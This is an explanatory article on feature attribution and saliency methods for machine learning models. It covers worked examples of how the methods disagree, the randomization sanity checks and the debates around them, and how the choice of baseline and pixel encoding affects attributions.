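# Misleading feature attributions: how they arise, and how human concepts and outside knowledge can anchor them

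## What a feature attribution computes

Feature attribution methods explain individual outputs of a machine learning model. A model takes an input made of many parts, such as the pixels of an X-ray, the words of a review or the columns of a patient's record, and returns a number, such as the probability of pneumonia. Each part is a feature, and an attribution gives every feature a score for how much it contributed to that number. For an image, the scores usually appear as a heatmap over the picture, called a saliency map.

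Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call attribution one of the main interfaces between users and complex models, from decision trees to deep neural networks. Researchers also apply it to language models, where it highlights the words that mattered for an output. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) studies these highlights alongside explanations that the model writes itself.

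The model is a function $f$, the input is a list of features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, and an attribution is a list of scores $\phi = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d)$ for the output $f(x)$. If the model sorts images into many classes, $f$ is the score of one chosen class, so the same photograph has one attribution for "dog" and another for "cat". This definition doesn't specify what "contributed" means. Each attribution method uses its own precise definition, and this causes a good deal of trouble.

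### One linear model, three attributions

A linear model hides nothing, so if two methods disagree about it, the disagreement has to come from their definitions. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

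Suppose a client has put 1,000 dollars into the first investment and 60 dollars into the second. The model predicts 1,050 + 600 = 1,650 dollars. Which investment contributed more?

The oldest of the common methods scores each feature by the gradient, the partial derivative $\partial f / \partial x_i$, which is the rate at which the output changes when that feature increases slightly and the others stay fixed. In the investment model the scores are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment scores much higher. These scores don't depend on the client's 1,000 and 60 dollars, so every client would get the same two. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied this method to image classifiers. They took the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel, dropped the sign, and kept the largest value among the pixel's colour channels. They reasoned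 that the size of a weight in a linear model shows how much its pixel matters, and that a deep network is approximately linear near any one image.

Gradient times input also accounts for the amounts invested, using the score $x_i \cdot \partial f / \partial x_i$. The first investment now gets 1,050 and the second 600, which reverses their order. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) interprets this product as an estimate of how the output would change if the feature went to zero. For a linear model the estimate is exact, so removing the first investment lowers the prediction by 1,050 dollars.

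Attribution methods measure contributions against a baseline, a reference input that stands for "feature absent". Zero is one sensible baseline, and the average client is another. Suppose the average client puts 1,200 dollars into the first investment and 20 into the second, for an average prediction of 1,460 dollars. Against this baseline, our client's 1,000 dollars in the first investment is 200 dollars below average.

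Shapley values, which come from the theory of how players in a game should divide a joint payoff, allow this kind of comparison. All features start out unknown and are revealed one at a time. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the expected output when that feature is revealed, averaged over all possible orders. If the two amounts vary independently among clients, revealing the first investment changes the expectation from 1,460 to 1,250 dollars, and then revealing the second changes it to 1,650. In the reverse order, the expectation goes from 1,460 to 1,860 and then to 1,650. The changes are the same in both orders, so the Shapley values are −210 dollars for the first investment and 400 for the second.

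| Method | First investment | Second investment | Sum | What the scores measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.05 | 10 | 11.05 | Change in the prediction per extra dollar |
| Gradient times input | 1,050 | 600 | 1,650 | Difference from a client who invested nothing |
| Shapley values | −210 | 400 | 190 | Difference from the average client |

None of these is a mistake. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar should look at the gradient, and someone who wonders why this client's forecast is above average should look at the Shapley values. But a reader who sees only "first investment: −210" may well wrongly conclude that the investment lost money.

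The sums in the table illustrate a property called completeness: the scores add up to the model's output minus its output at the baseline,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x'),$$

where $x'$ is the baseline (or, for Shapley values, to the output minus the average output). Gradient times input passes on this model, since 1,650 − 0 = 1,650, and so do Shapley values, since 1,650 − 1,460 = 190. The gradient's 11.05 corresponds to no difference in output at all. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness is what gives the size and sign of a score a meaning: a score of 400 stands for 400 dollars of predicted capital. It does not tell anyone which baseline to use, though.

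Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, found the same split in simulated data, where they knew the true effect of every variable. One variable had a mean of 2, and each one-unit increase in it raised the outcome by one unit. Its contribution averages 2 when measured against a baseline of zero, but 0 when measured against the variable's own mean. They argue that much of the disagreement between popular methods comes from such differences in what the methods measure, and less from some methods being better than others.

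### Methods for models that are not linear

A gradient measures only the slope at the current input, so it can miss a feature's effect when a neural network's output has risen and then leveled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a simple example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the model's only feature gets no credit for moving the output from 0 to 1. Multiplying the gradient by the input still gives zero.

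Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 from 0 to 1 and 0 from 1 to 2. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which is the whole change in the output. Integrated gradients satisfy completeness for any model that is differentiable almost everywhere, which includes the usual networks. The user has to supply the baseline. For vision models, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image, and they advise checking that the model's output at the baseline is close to zero.

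An example by Sarpong and Commey shows how much the choice of baseline matters. For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1), integrated gradients with the baseline (0, 0) gives each feature ½. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, because only the second differs from the baseline. Both attributions are complete, and the model and the prediction are the same in both cases.

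Occlusion dispenses with derivatives. It replaces a feature with a baseline value, runs the model again and records the drop:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } x_i')$$

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square over photographs and measured how the probability of the correct class changed. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and with the face hidden and the ball visible, the network's top answer became "tennis ball". The method is easy to understand, but Ancona and colleagues show that the resulting map of scores changes with the size of the square. The scores also don't generally add up to the output. In the product example, setting either feature to zero reduces the output from 1 to 0, so each feature gets a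 score of 1 and the scores sum to 2.

Shapley values avoid this double counting by averaging over orders. Written out in full,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all features, $v(S)$ is the output to expect when only the features in $S$ are known, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the method known as SHAP on this formula. They took $v(S)$ to be the conditional expectation $E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$, and proved that, once $v$ is settled, Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: they add up to the output, they give nothing to missing features, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model makes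 its contribution larger.

The scores depend on how $v$ is defined. Conditional expectations are hard to estimate, so programs commonly fill in the unknown features with values from other records, as if all features were independent. When features are correlated, this gives different scores. Exact calculation also becomes impractical as features are added, because each one doubles the number of subsets. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around 20 features in the general case, beyond which software uses sampling instead.

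Two methods can also use the same baseline, both satisfy completeness, and still give different attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, because it is the smaller value along the straight line from the baseline to the input and so alone determines the output. Shapley values split the credit evenly, because neither feature can raise the minimum without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

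LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, replaces the model with a simple imitation that holds only near one input. It first cuts the input into parts that a person can recognize, such as words or patches of similar pixels. It then makes many copies of the input with random parts switched off, runs the model on each copy, and fits a linear model $g$ to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores. Formally, LIME looks for the $g$ that minimizes

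$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x, z)^2 / \sigma^2\big),$$

where $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is the list of parts still switched on in it, $D$ is a distance, $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off, and $\Omega$ penalizes complexity, in practice by capping the number of parts with a non-zero score. Ribeiro and colleagues are frank about where this breaks down. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of present and absent patches can explain it. Lundberg and Lee add that LIME's weighting is a rule of thumb, and they derive a different weighting under which the same regression yields Shapley values.

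Grad-CAM, a method for image networks from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works on a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. Such a layer holds a stack of small grids $A^k$, the feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over each grid to get a weight for it, adds up the weighted grids, and throws away whatever is negative:

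$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Here $Z$ is the number of cells in a grid. In the original paper's networks, the map had 14 by 14 cells, which software then stretches over the picture. The map's blobs look smooth partly because of this stretching. The map shows regions that support the class, but not evidence against it. The method uses no baseline and does not satisfy completeness.

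### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on distinguishing two qualities that can make an attribution look good. An attribution is faithful if it accurately reflects what the model computes, and plausible if it agrees with what a person expects.

An attribution can be plausible without being faithful to the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared an image classifier's saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in a picture without a trained model or training data. Some of the pictures looked strikingly alike. The outline of a bird is a convincing reason for the answer "bird", but the edge detector's outline contains no information about any classifier.

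Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of the opposite. They trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of the held-out test posts correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These words have no obvious connection to atheism, but "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The counts make it likely, though not certain, that the scores were faithful, since a classifier gains accuracy by using such a word.

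Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation, so human approval measures plausibility instead. They prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since an attribution reduces a complicated computation to a short list of scores and is bound to be inaccurate for some inputs. Researchers have to rely on indirect measures, whose results can vary across tasks and models, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still describes validation as an open problem.

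### When an attribution contradicts what the reader knows

Imagine a classifier that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, and a saliency map whose highest scores lie in a corner of the image, well outside the lungs. A radiologist would find this odd. There are four possible reasons for it:

- The scores do not reflect the model. Perhaps the corner contains a sharp edge, and the method would highlight it whatever the network had learned. Randomization tests, which replace the learned weights with random ones and check whether the map changes, can expose this.
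- The scores answer a different question from the reader's. The radiologist wants to know what sets this patient apart from a healthy one, while the map measures the difference from an all-black image.
- The model relies on something unexpected. The corner may hold a hospital's tag, and that hospital may treat more pneumonia than others.
- The reader's knowledge is wrong, and the corner contains a real sign of disease that radiologists have missed. Selvaraju and colleagues have something like this in mind when they write that explanations from systems much stronger than people, as in chess or Go, could teach people to decide better. They offer it as an aim, not a finding.

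Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because every experimental test they could think of failed to separate errors in the model, errors in the attribution method and side effects of the test itself. If someone deletes the highest-scoring pixels and the output drops, the pixels may have mattered, or the network may never have been trained on images with holes in them. Even a perfectly faithful attribution describes only the model. If it highlights the corner of an X-ray, finding out whether the model has picked up a hospital tag or a real sign of pneumonia requires evidence about patients.

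Suppose the map had highlighted the lungs instead. That alone would show only that the map matches readers' expectations, though most readers would be satisfied and look no further. An attribution is evidence about a model only to the extent that a different model would have produced a different attribution. An edge detector, for example, would trace the lungs equally well whether the classifier relied on them, read the hospital tag, or was untrained.

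An attribution can also help people make better decisions without showing what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would do better with the highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, but the highlights would not show which words the model had used.

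## Saliency maps that barely depend on the model

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested in two ways whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a network's weights with random numbers in one test and retrained the network on shuffled labels in the other, then compared the new saliency maps with the old ones.

### Randomizing the weights

An image network computes in layers, from a bottom layer that reads the pixels to a top layer that outputs the class scores. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the top layer's weights with random numbers, then the next layer's as well, and so on down until no learned weights remained. After each step, they recomputed the saliency map for the same picture. They called this cascading randomization. In a variant, they randomized only one layer at a time and kept the learned weights in all the others, to see how much a map depends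 on each layer.

They randomized Inception v3, a classifier for the labeled photographs in ImageNet, in 17 steps. They also used two small networks, one convolutional (it slides the same small filters across the whole picture) and one fully connected, that classified the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small pictures of clothing in Fashion MNIST.

They compared maps using four measures of similarity. Two were rank correlations between the pixel scores, one using signed scores and the other absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the maps patch by patch in brightness, contrast and pattern. The fourth compares the directions of the edges in each part of the maps. As a check, they compared gradient maps for 50 photographs with random noise, and all four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

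The gradient and Grad-CAM both passed, because their maps changed as the network lost its learned weights. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method popular for its clean pictures, failed. So did guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. In one example, Adebayo and colleagues used a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. The guided backpropagation map from the trained network was virtually indistinguishable from the map from the same network with completely random weights.

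A bug in the original code exaggerated this last group of results. It kept guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM maps identical even after the randomization had reached the early layers, as Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed in *When Explanations Lie*. In their own run, guided backpropagation maps still did not depend on the last layer at all. So the failure is real, but it concerns the later layers more than the whole network.

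### Retraining on shuffled labels

For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels at random, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 8. They then trained a network until it got more than 95% of these labels right, which it could do only by memorizing them. On new pictures it did no better than guessing. They compared it with a network that had the same architecture and training pictures but had learned from the true labels how pictures relate to labels. If saliency maps for CT scans stayed the same after a network was retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the maps could not have explained anything about the link between scan and diagnosis.

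They ran this test on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. The results broadly match those of the first test, though guided backpropagation reacted somewhat more:

| Method | After randomizing the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Map changes, but still gives positive scores to most of the digit |
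| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Outline remains, signs scramble | Outline remains, signs change |

### Why the outline outlasts the signs

Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. In the Inception v3 test, the shape of a bird was still visible in their maps after several steps of randomization, and the rank correlation of absolute values also stayed high. But the rank correlation of signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, so pixels that had counted for the class now counted against it about half the time.

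The cause is the multiplication by the input. The score of a pixel is $x_i g_i$, where $x_i$ is the pixel's brightness and $g_i$ its gradient (for integrated gradients with a black baseline, its average gradient). A black pixel has $x_i = 0$ and scores zero whatever the network has learned. On MNIST, where the background is black, only the digit's pixels can have nonzero scores. When Adebayo and colleagues replaced the gradient with random numbers, the structure of the input still dominated the result, especially in images that are mostly zeros.

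A short calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose a white digit ($x_i = 1$) covers a fifth of a black picture, and the gradients $g$ and $g'$ of two networks are independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. The two maps are $x_i g_i$ and $x_i g'_i$. With the signs kept, their correlation is zero, because $g_i g'_i$ averages zero. With the signs dropped, it is

$$\frac{\tfrac{2}{\pi}\, q(1-q)}{q - \tfrac{2}{\pi}\, q^2} \approx 0.58 \quad \text{for } q = 0.2,$$

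where $q$ is the share of white pixels and $2/\pi$ comes from the average size of a Gaussian number. The two networks have nothing in common, yet their maps correlate at 0.58 because both contain the same digit. A heatmap in a single colour drops the signs in the same way, and its reader sees a convincing digit or bird.

### How guided backpropagation redraws the picture

Software computes a gradient backwards, starting from the class score and working down through the layers. At each ReLU unit, a signal $R$ arrives from above. The ordinary gradient passes it on if the unit was active, meaning that its input $y$ was positive. Guided backpropagation adds the condition that the signal must be positive too:

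$$T_{\text{gradient}} = \mathbb{1}[y > 0]\, R, \qquad T_{\text{guided}} = \mathbb{1}[y > 0]\; \mathbb{1}[R > 0]\; R,$$

where $T$ is what the unit sends down and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

This small change has a large effect, which Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out for a network with random weights and a single layer of filters. Consider one small patch $y$ of the picture. Every filter $w$ that responds to the patch adds a copy of itself to the map at that spot, multiplied by the weight that connects it to the class score. These weights are random, so about half are negative, and in the ordinary gradient the copies cancel out and leave noise. Guided backpropagation throws away the negative ones. What remains is a sum of filters that all responded to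 the patch, and a filter responds only if it points roughly in the patch's direction ($w \cdot y > 0$). Averaged over many random filters, the deviations cancel and the patch is left:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, w \; \mathbb{1}[w \cdot y > 0] \,\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \cdot \frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert},$$

where $c$ is the standard deviation of the random weights. Put the patches back in their places and the result is approximately the input picture, for any class. Nie and colleagues showed this with a photograph of a cat and a random network of 256 filters. The guided backpropagation map was recognizably the cat, while the plain gradient gave noise. The trick works because filters are small, so a moderate number of them is enough to reconstruct each patch. In a fully connected network, where every unit looks at the whole picture, even 70,000 units gave a worse picture than 64 filters did in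 the convolutional one.

Training changes the filters, which makes the reconstruction partial. The first layer of a trained image network consists largely of filters that respond to edges, so patches without edges drop out. Later convolutional layers remove more of the background, leaving a crisp outline of the main object. But according to Nie and colleagues, this filtering is the same whichever class the map is supposed to explain. They tested this on VGG-16, a standard ImageNet classifier, by altering a panda photograph very slightly so that the network labeled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same. They also compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet pictures, and again the guided backpropagation maps differed far less than the gradient maps.

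This explains why the maps resemble an edge detector's output. Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and its variants, which did worst in the randomization tests, also produced the maps with the strongest resemblance. When they blacked out everything in a photograph except its edges, the guided backpropagation map looked much the same.

Even the ordinary gradient can trace edges in an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that passes the responses of a single 3-by-3 filter through a ReLU and adds them up. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions around it are active. This pattern stays the same across an evenly coloured area and changes at an edge, so the gradient does too. They suggest that something similar may happen in networks with many layers, but they proved it only for the single-filter network.

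### How later layers drop out of the calculation

Many other methods also replace the gradient with a rule of their own for passing scores down through the network. The best known is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts with the class score and hands it down, with each unit dividing its share among the units below that contributed to it. One popular version, the $z^+$ rule, counts positive contributions only:

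$$r_j = \sum_i \frac{[w_{ij} h_j]^+}{\sum_k [w_{ik} h_k]^+}\; r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the share of upper unit $i$, $h_j$ is the activation of lower unit $j$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight between them, and $[\cdot]^+$ turns negative numbers into zero.

Sixt and colleagues noticed what happens when this rule runs through many layers. Each layer multiplies the shares by a matrix without negative entries, and a long product of such matrices gradually forgets what it started with. Take a toy network with two units per layer, where every layer divides the shares according to the same matrix:

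$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the explanation for "cat" starts with everything on the first unit, (1, 0), and the explanation for "dog" with everything on the second, (0, 1). One layer down, the shares are (0.70, 0.30) and (0.40, 0.60). After two layers they are (0.61, 0.39) and (0.52, 0.48), and after four they are nearly the same, at (0.575, 0.425) and (0.567, 0.433). Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, such a product of matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting point into a multiple of one fixed vector. The top layers decide the class, but once the product has converged they can only change the map's scale, which the software removes by normalizing when it draws the picture.

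Real networks behaved as the theorem predicts. On 200 ImageNet images, Sixt and colleagues compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. The structural similarity (SSIM) between the two maps was very close to 1 for the methods that converge and 0.4 to 0.8 for the rest. One LRP variant produced nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". Deep Taylor decomposition, Excitation Backprop and PatternAttribution, which all use modified rules, had the same problem.

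Of the modified methods that Sixt and colleagues examined, only DeepLIFT passed. It keeps both positive and negative contributions and lets them influence each other as it works back through the layers. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged like the others, which is good evidence that they had found the right cause. Their theory still has gaps. It covers guided backpropagation only through Nie and colleagues' analysis, and its explanation of PatternAttribution rests partly on measurements of one set of learned patterns.

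Few people noticed this because, as Sixt and colleagues point out, an odd map is easy to blame on the network when nobody knows what the correct map would be. The usual test pictures also contain a single object, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right place. Sixt and colleagues add that insensitivity to later layers may do little harm in some applications. Alzheimer's disease, for example, affects the whole brain, and local details in a brain scan are enough to predict it.

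*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) notes that these maps have helped researchers detect spurious correlations. It argues that the maps show the input information that goes into a decision but do not score the inputs. If this is right, the maps can still be useful, but a bright pixel does not mean a large contribution.

### Objections to the randomization test

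Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept that a saliency map should depend on the model but doubt that the original experiments measured this dependence properly. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a good map for the trained network highlights the digit, and a map for a random network may well highlight it too. The maps would then look alike because of the pictures, regardless of the method.

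In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder: it determines both what the trained network learns and which pictures the researchers use to compare the maps. Yona and Greenfeld therefore propose looking at the difference between maps over a range of tasks,

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big[\, S(x; M_t) - S(x; M') \,\big]\; P(T = t \mid X = x),$$

where $S$ is the saliency map, $M_t$ a network trained on task $t$, $M'$ a random network, and the last factor the probability of the task given the picture.

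They then designed tasks for which the correct map would not simply cover the main object. In one, they deleted the bottom half of each digit with 50% probability and trained a network to recognize which pictures were incomplete. On a complete digit, the guided backpropagation map for this network differed clearly from the map for a random network. In another, they put two ImageNet pictures side by side, one from a group of five classes that included espresso and one from a second group that included baboons. Only the picture from the first group determined the label. After they fine-tuned a network on these pairs to about 77% accuracy, both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso. For a random network, and for the same network before fine-tuning, both methods highlighted both pictures. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that both methods pass on these tasks, so the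 test gives no reason to prefer either.

These results conflict with the earlier ones less than they seem to. Yona and Greenfeld compared networks that differ throughout, and didn't try randomizing only the top layers. Guided backpropagation depends on the convolutional layers, as Nie and colleagues had already shown, so it can distinguish a network that has learned to detect cups of coffee from one that hasn't. But its maps still don't clearly show which class the evidence favours. Yona and Greenfeld also judged the maps by eye on a few examples, so their experiments show that guided backpropagation can react to training, but not how reliably.

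Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, start from conflicting results on two tests. Guided backpropagation and LRP do badly on the test that randomizes the model. But when the team blurred the picture patch by patch and checked whether blurring high-scoring patches reduced the output most, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Most of the team had helped invent LRP and so had a stake in the outcome, but their two main arguments can be checked independently.

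The first argument concerns noise. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is around zero and so is the factor. A method that printed fresh random numbers for every picture would therefore pass the test with an excellent score. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, which may account for some of their success. The same goes for the other similarity measures in principle, since unrelated noise has no correlation of any kind.

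The second argument is that randomizing from the top leaves the lower layers intact. The network computes $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ stands for the lower layers and $g$ for the randomized upper ones. If $\phi$ doesn't depend on a pixel, the output can't depend on it for any choice of $g$, so a faithful map has to give that pixel zero both before and after randomization. In VGG-16, Binder and colleagues found that a lake surface and a lawn stayed irrelevant after they randomized everything above layer 12. When they randomized one layer of a network with skip connections, which carry signals around a layer as well as through it, many class scores hardly changed, so a faithful map should hardly change either.

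Randomizing every layer answers most of the second argument, because no learned $\phi$ is left. The argument also can't justify a map that is nearly identical for a cat and a dog, because the two classes may share irrelevant pixels but shouldn't share all the relevant ones. A weakness in the blurring test that favours guided backpropagation may partly explain the contradiction between the tests. Blurring destroys edges, and losing the outline of the main object probably hurts almost any classifier, so a method that draws outlines could do well even if its maps depend little on the particular network.

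Failing the test is the strongest evidence against a method when all the layers are randomized, the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions, and the correct map would not simply cover the main object. A map that stays the same under these conditions is no use for debugging a model, because it would look the same if the model had learned nothing. Passing is much weaker evidence in a method's favor, because it shows only that the map, unlike an edge detector's output, changes when the weights are randomized. A stream of random numbers would also pass, as would a method that reacts to the weights in some irrelevant way. Adebayo and colleagues presented the tests as a way to reject methods for particular purposes, not to decide which of the remaining methods is best.

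### From sanity check to standard comparison

Researchers in 2026 still cite the test as a warning and run it as an experiment. Sarpong and Commey list "sanity-check failure" as the typical result of modified backpropagation rules, such as guided backpropagation, in a table of hidden choices and the failures they tend to cause.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) uses cascading randomization to test the backward calculation that produces the map, rather than the map itself. It describes this calculation as a game in which two players choose routes from the output down to the pixels. An attribution map adds up the routes that end at each pixel. The routes have a probability distribution, and the Hellinger distance, which measures the difference between two distributions, separates trained from randomized networks even where their maps look alike. So the weights do affect the calculation,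 but adding up the routes removes some of the difference. The finding is useful to someone who works with the routes directly, but it doesn't help a radiologist who sees only the heatmap.

The paper also explains that the issue has become more pressing because researchers now use attributions to correct image models, steer what language models write, and locate the components of a network that perform a task. If nobody inspects the attributions, one that ignores the weights could misdirect an automatic procedure.

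*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes that all interpretability research routinely include a comparison with random networks. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that responded to the people's emotions, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. The paper collects similar cases from AI, where saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and other methods produced plausible explanations of random networks.

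The proposed remedy works like an ordinary significance test. The researcher picks a number $T$ that measures how well an explanation fits the network. For an attribution, this could be the correlation between the scores and what actually happens to the output when someone changes the features. The researcher computes $T$ for the trained network, then repeats the whole analysis on $B$ randomized copies and calculates

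$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B + 1},$$

where $\#$ counts the randomized copies that do at least as well as the trained network. Twenty copies are enough to get below the customary 0.05, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

The experiments in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* use probes rather than attributions. Probes are simple classifiers that predict some property from a network's internal activations. At every layer of the language model BERT, probes could tell positive from negative film reviews far better than chance, but not significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 randomized copies of the model. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than their randomized copies. Much of the information was already present in the numbers that represent the individual words, and random layers preserved it.

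None of these studies applied the same significance test to saliency maps, but doing so would avoid one of the problems that Binder and colleagues found. Random scores would fail the test because they would predict the effects of changing features no better in the trained network than in the randomized copies. An edge detector might still pass if trained networks react more strongly to outlines than random ones do. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the comparison a low bar because, even after it removes false positives, several incompatible explanations can fit the same trained network equally well.

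## Credit for features that are unused, uninformative or absent

A saliency map that passes the randomization tests depends on the model, but its scores can still surprise a reader. A correct program can give a score of zero to a black pixel that decided the prediction, half the credit to a column that the model ignores, or a large score to a measurement unrelated to the disease. Each score follows from the method's definition, but it surprises readers because they had a different question in mind.

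### Black pixels and shifted inputs

As we saw with the MNIST digits, integrated gradients with a black baseline always give black pixels a score of zero, even when the model relies on them. For example, a detector for dark spots might look at a single pixel and compute $f(x) = 1 - x$, where 0 is black and 1 is white. It outputs 1 for a black pixel. The pixel's score is $(0 - 0) \times (-1) = 0$ with a black baseline and $(0 - 1) \times (-1) = 1$ with a white one. Both attributions are complete, because each equals the output for the pixel minus the output for the baseline.

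Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the output at the baseline is close to zero. This check would catch the problem here, because the detector outputs 1 for black. It gives less protection with a real classifier, which may output a score near zero for an all-black image and still rely on the black pupils to recognize a face.

Which number stands for black is itself a programmer's choice. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed how this choice affects attributions. They trained a network on MNIST digits whose pixels ran from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For a second network, they subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the biases, the constants that the units in the first layer add to their weighted sums. If $m$ is the shift, then

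$$w^\top (x + m) + (b - w^\top m) = w^\top x + b,$$

so each unit computes exactly what it did before. The two networks have the same weights, gradients and outputs. Kindermans and colleagues argue that their saliency maps should be the same too, a requirement they call input invariance.

The gradient and guided backpropagation passed this test, but gradient times input failed. A pixel with a gradient of 3 scores 3 if white and 0 if black in the first encoding, but 0 if white and −3 if black in the second. The nonzero scores move from the digit to its background, although the network's output for every picture is unchanged. Integrated gradients failed with a baseline of all zeros, but passed when the baseline was an image filled with the smallest pixel value in the data, which is black in both encodings.

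This second baseline also fails if the shift is not uniform. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard to every picture and corrected the biases again, the checkerboard appeared in the integrated gradients maps with either baseline. They also found a way to choose a shift so that gradient times input produces a map they had designed in advance, and demonstrated it with a hand-drawn cat.

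These results are a stronger argument against leaving the baseline unstated than against integrated gradients itself. A baseline of zero is black in the first encoding and white in the second, so the two maps compare the digit with different images. If the baseline shifts with the data, $x - x'$ and the map stay the same, even with the checkerboard. But people looking at a heatmap usually don't know how the pixels were encoded. If the software first subtracts the average colour, for example, a baseline of zero is an image in that colour. Kindermans and colleagues add that such problems are harder to notice in sound or text, where people can't easily check the scores by eye.

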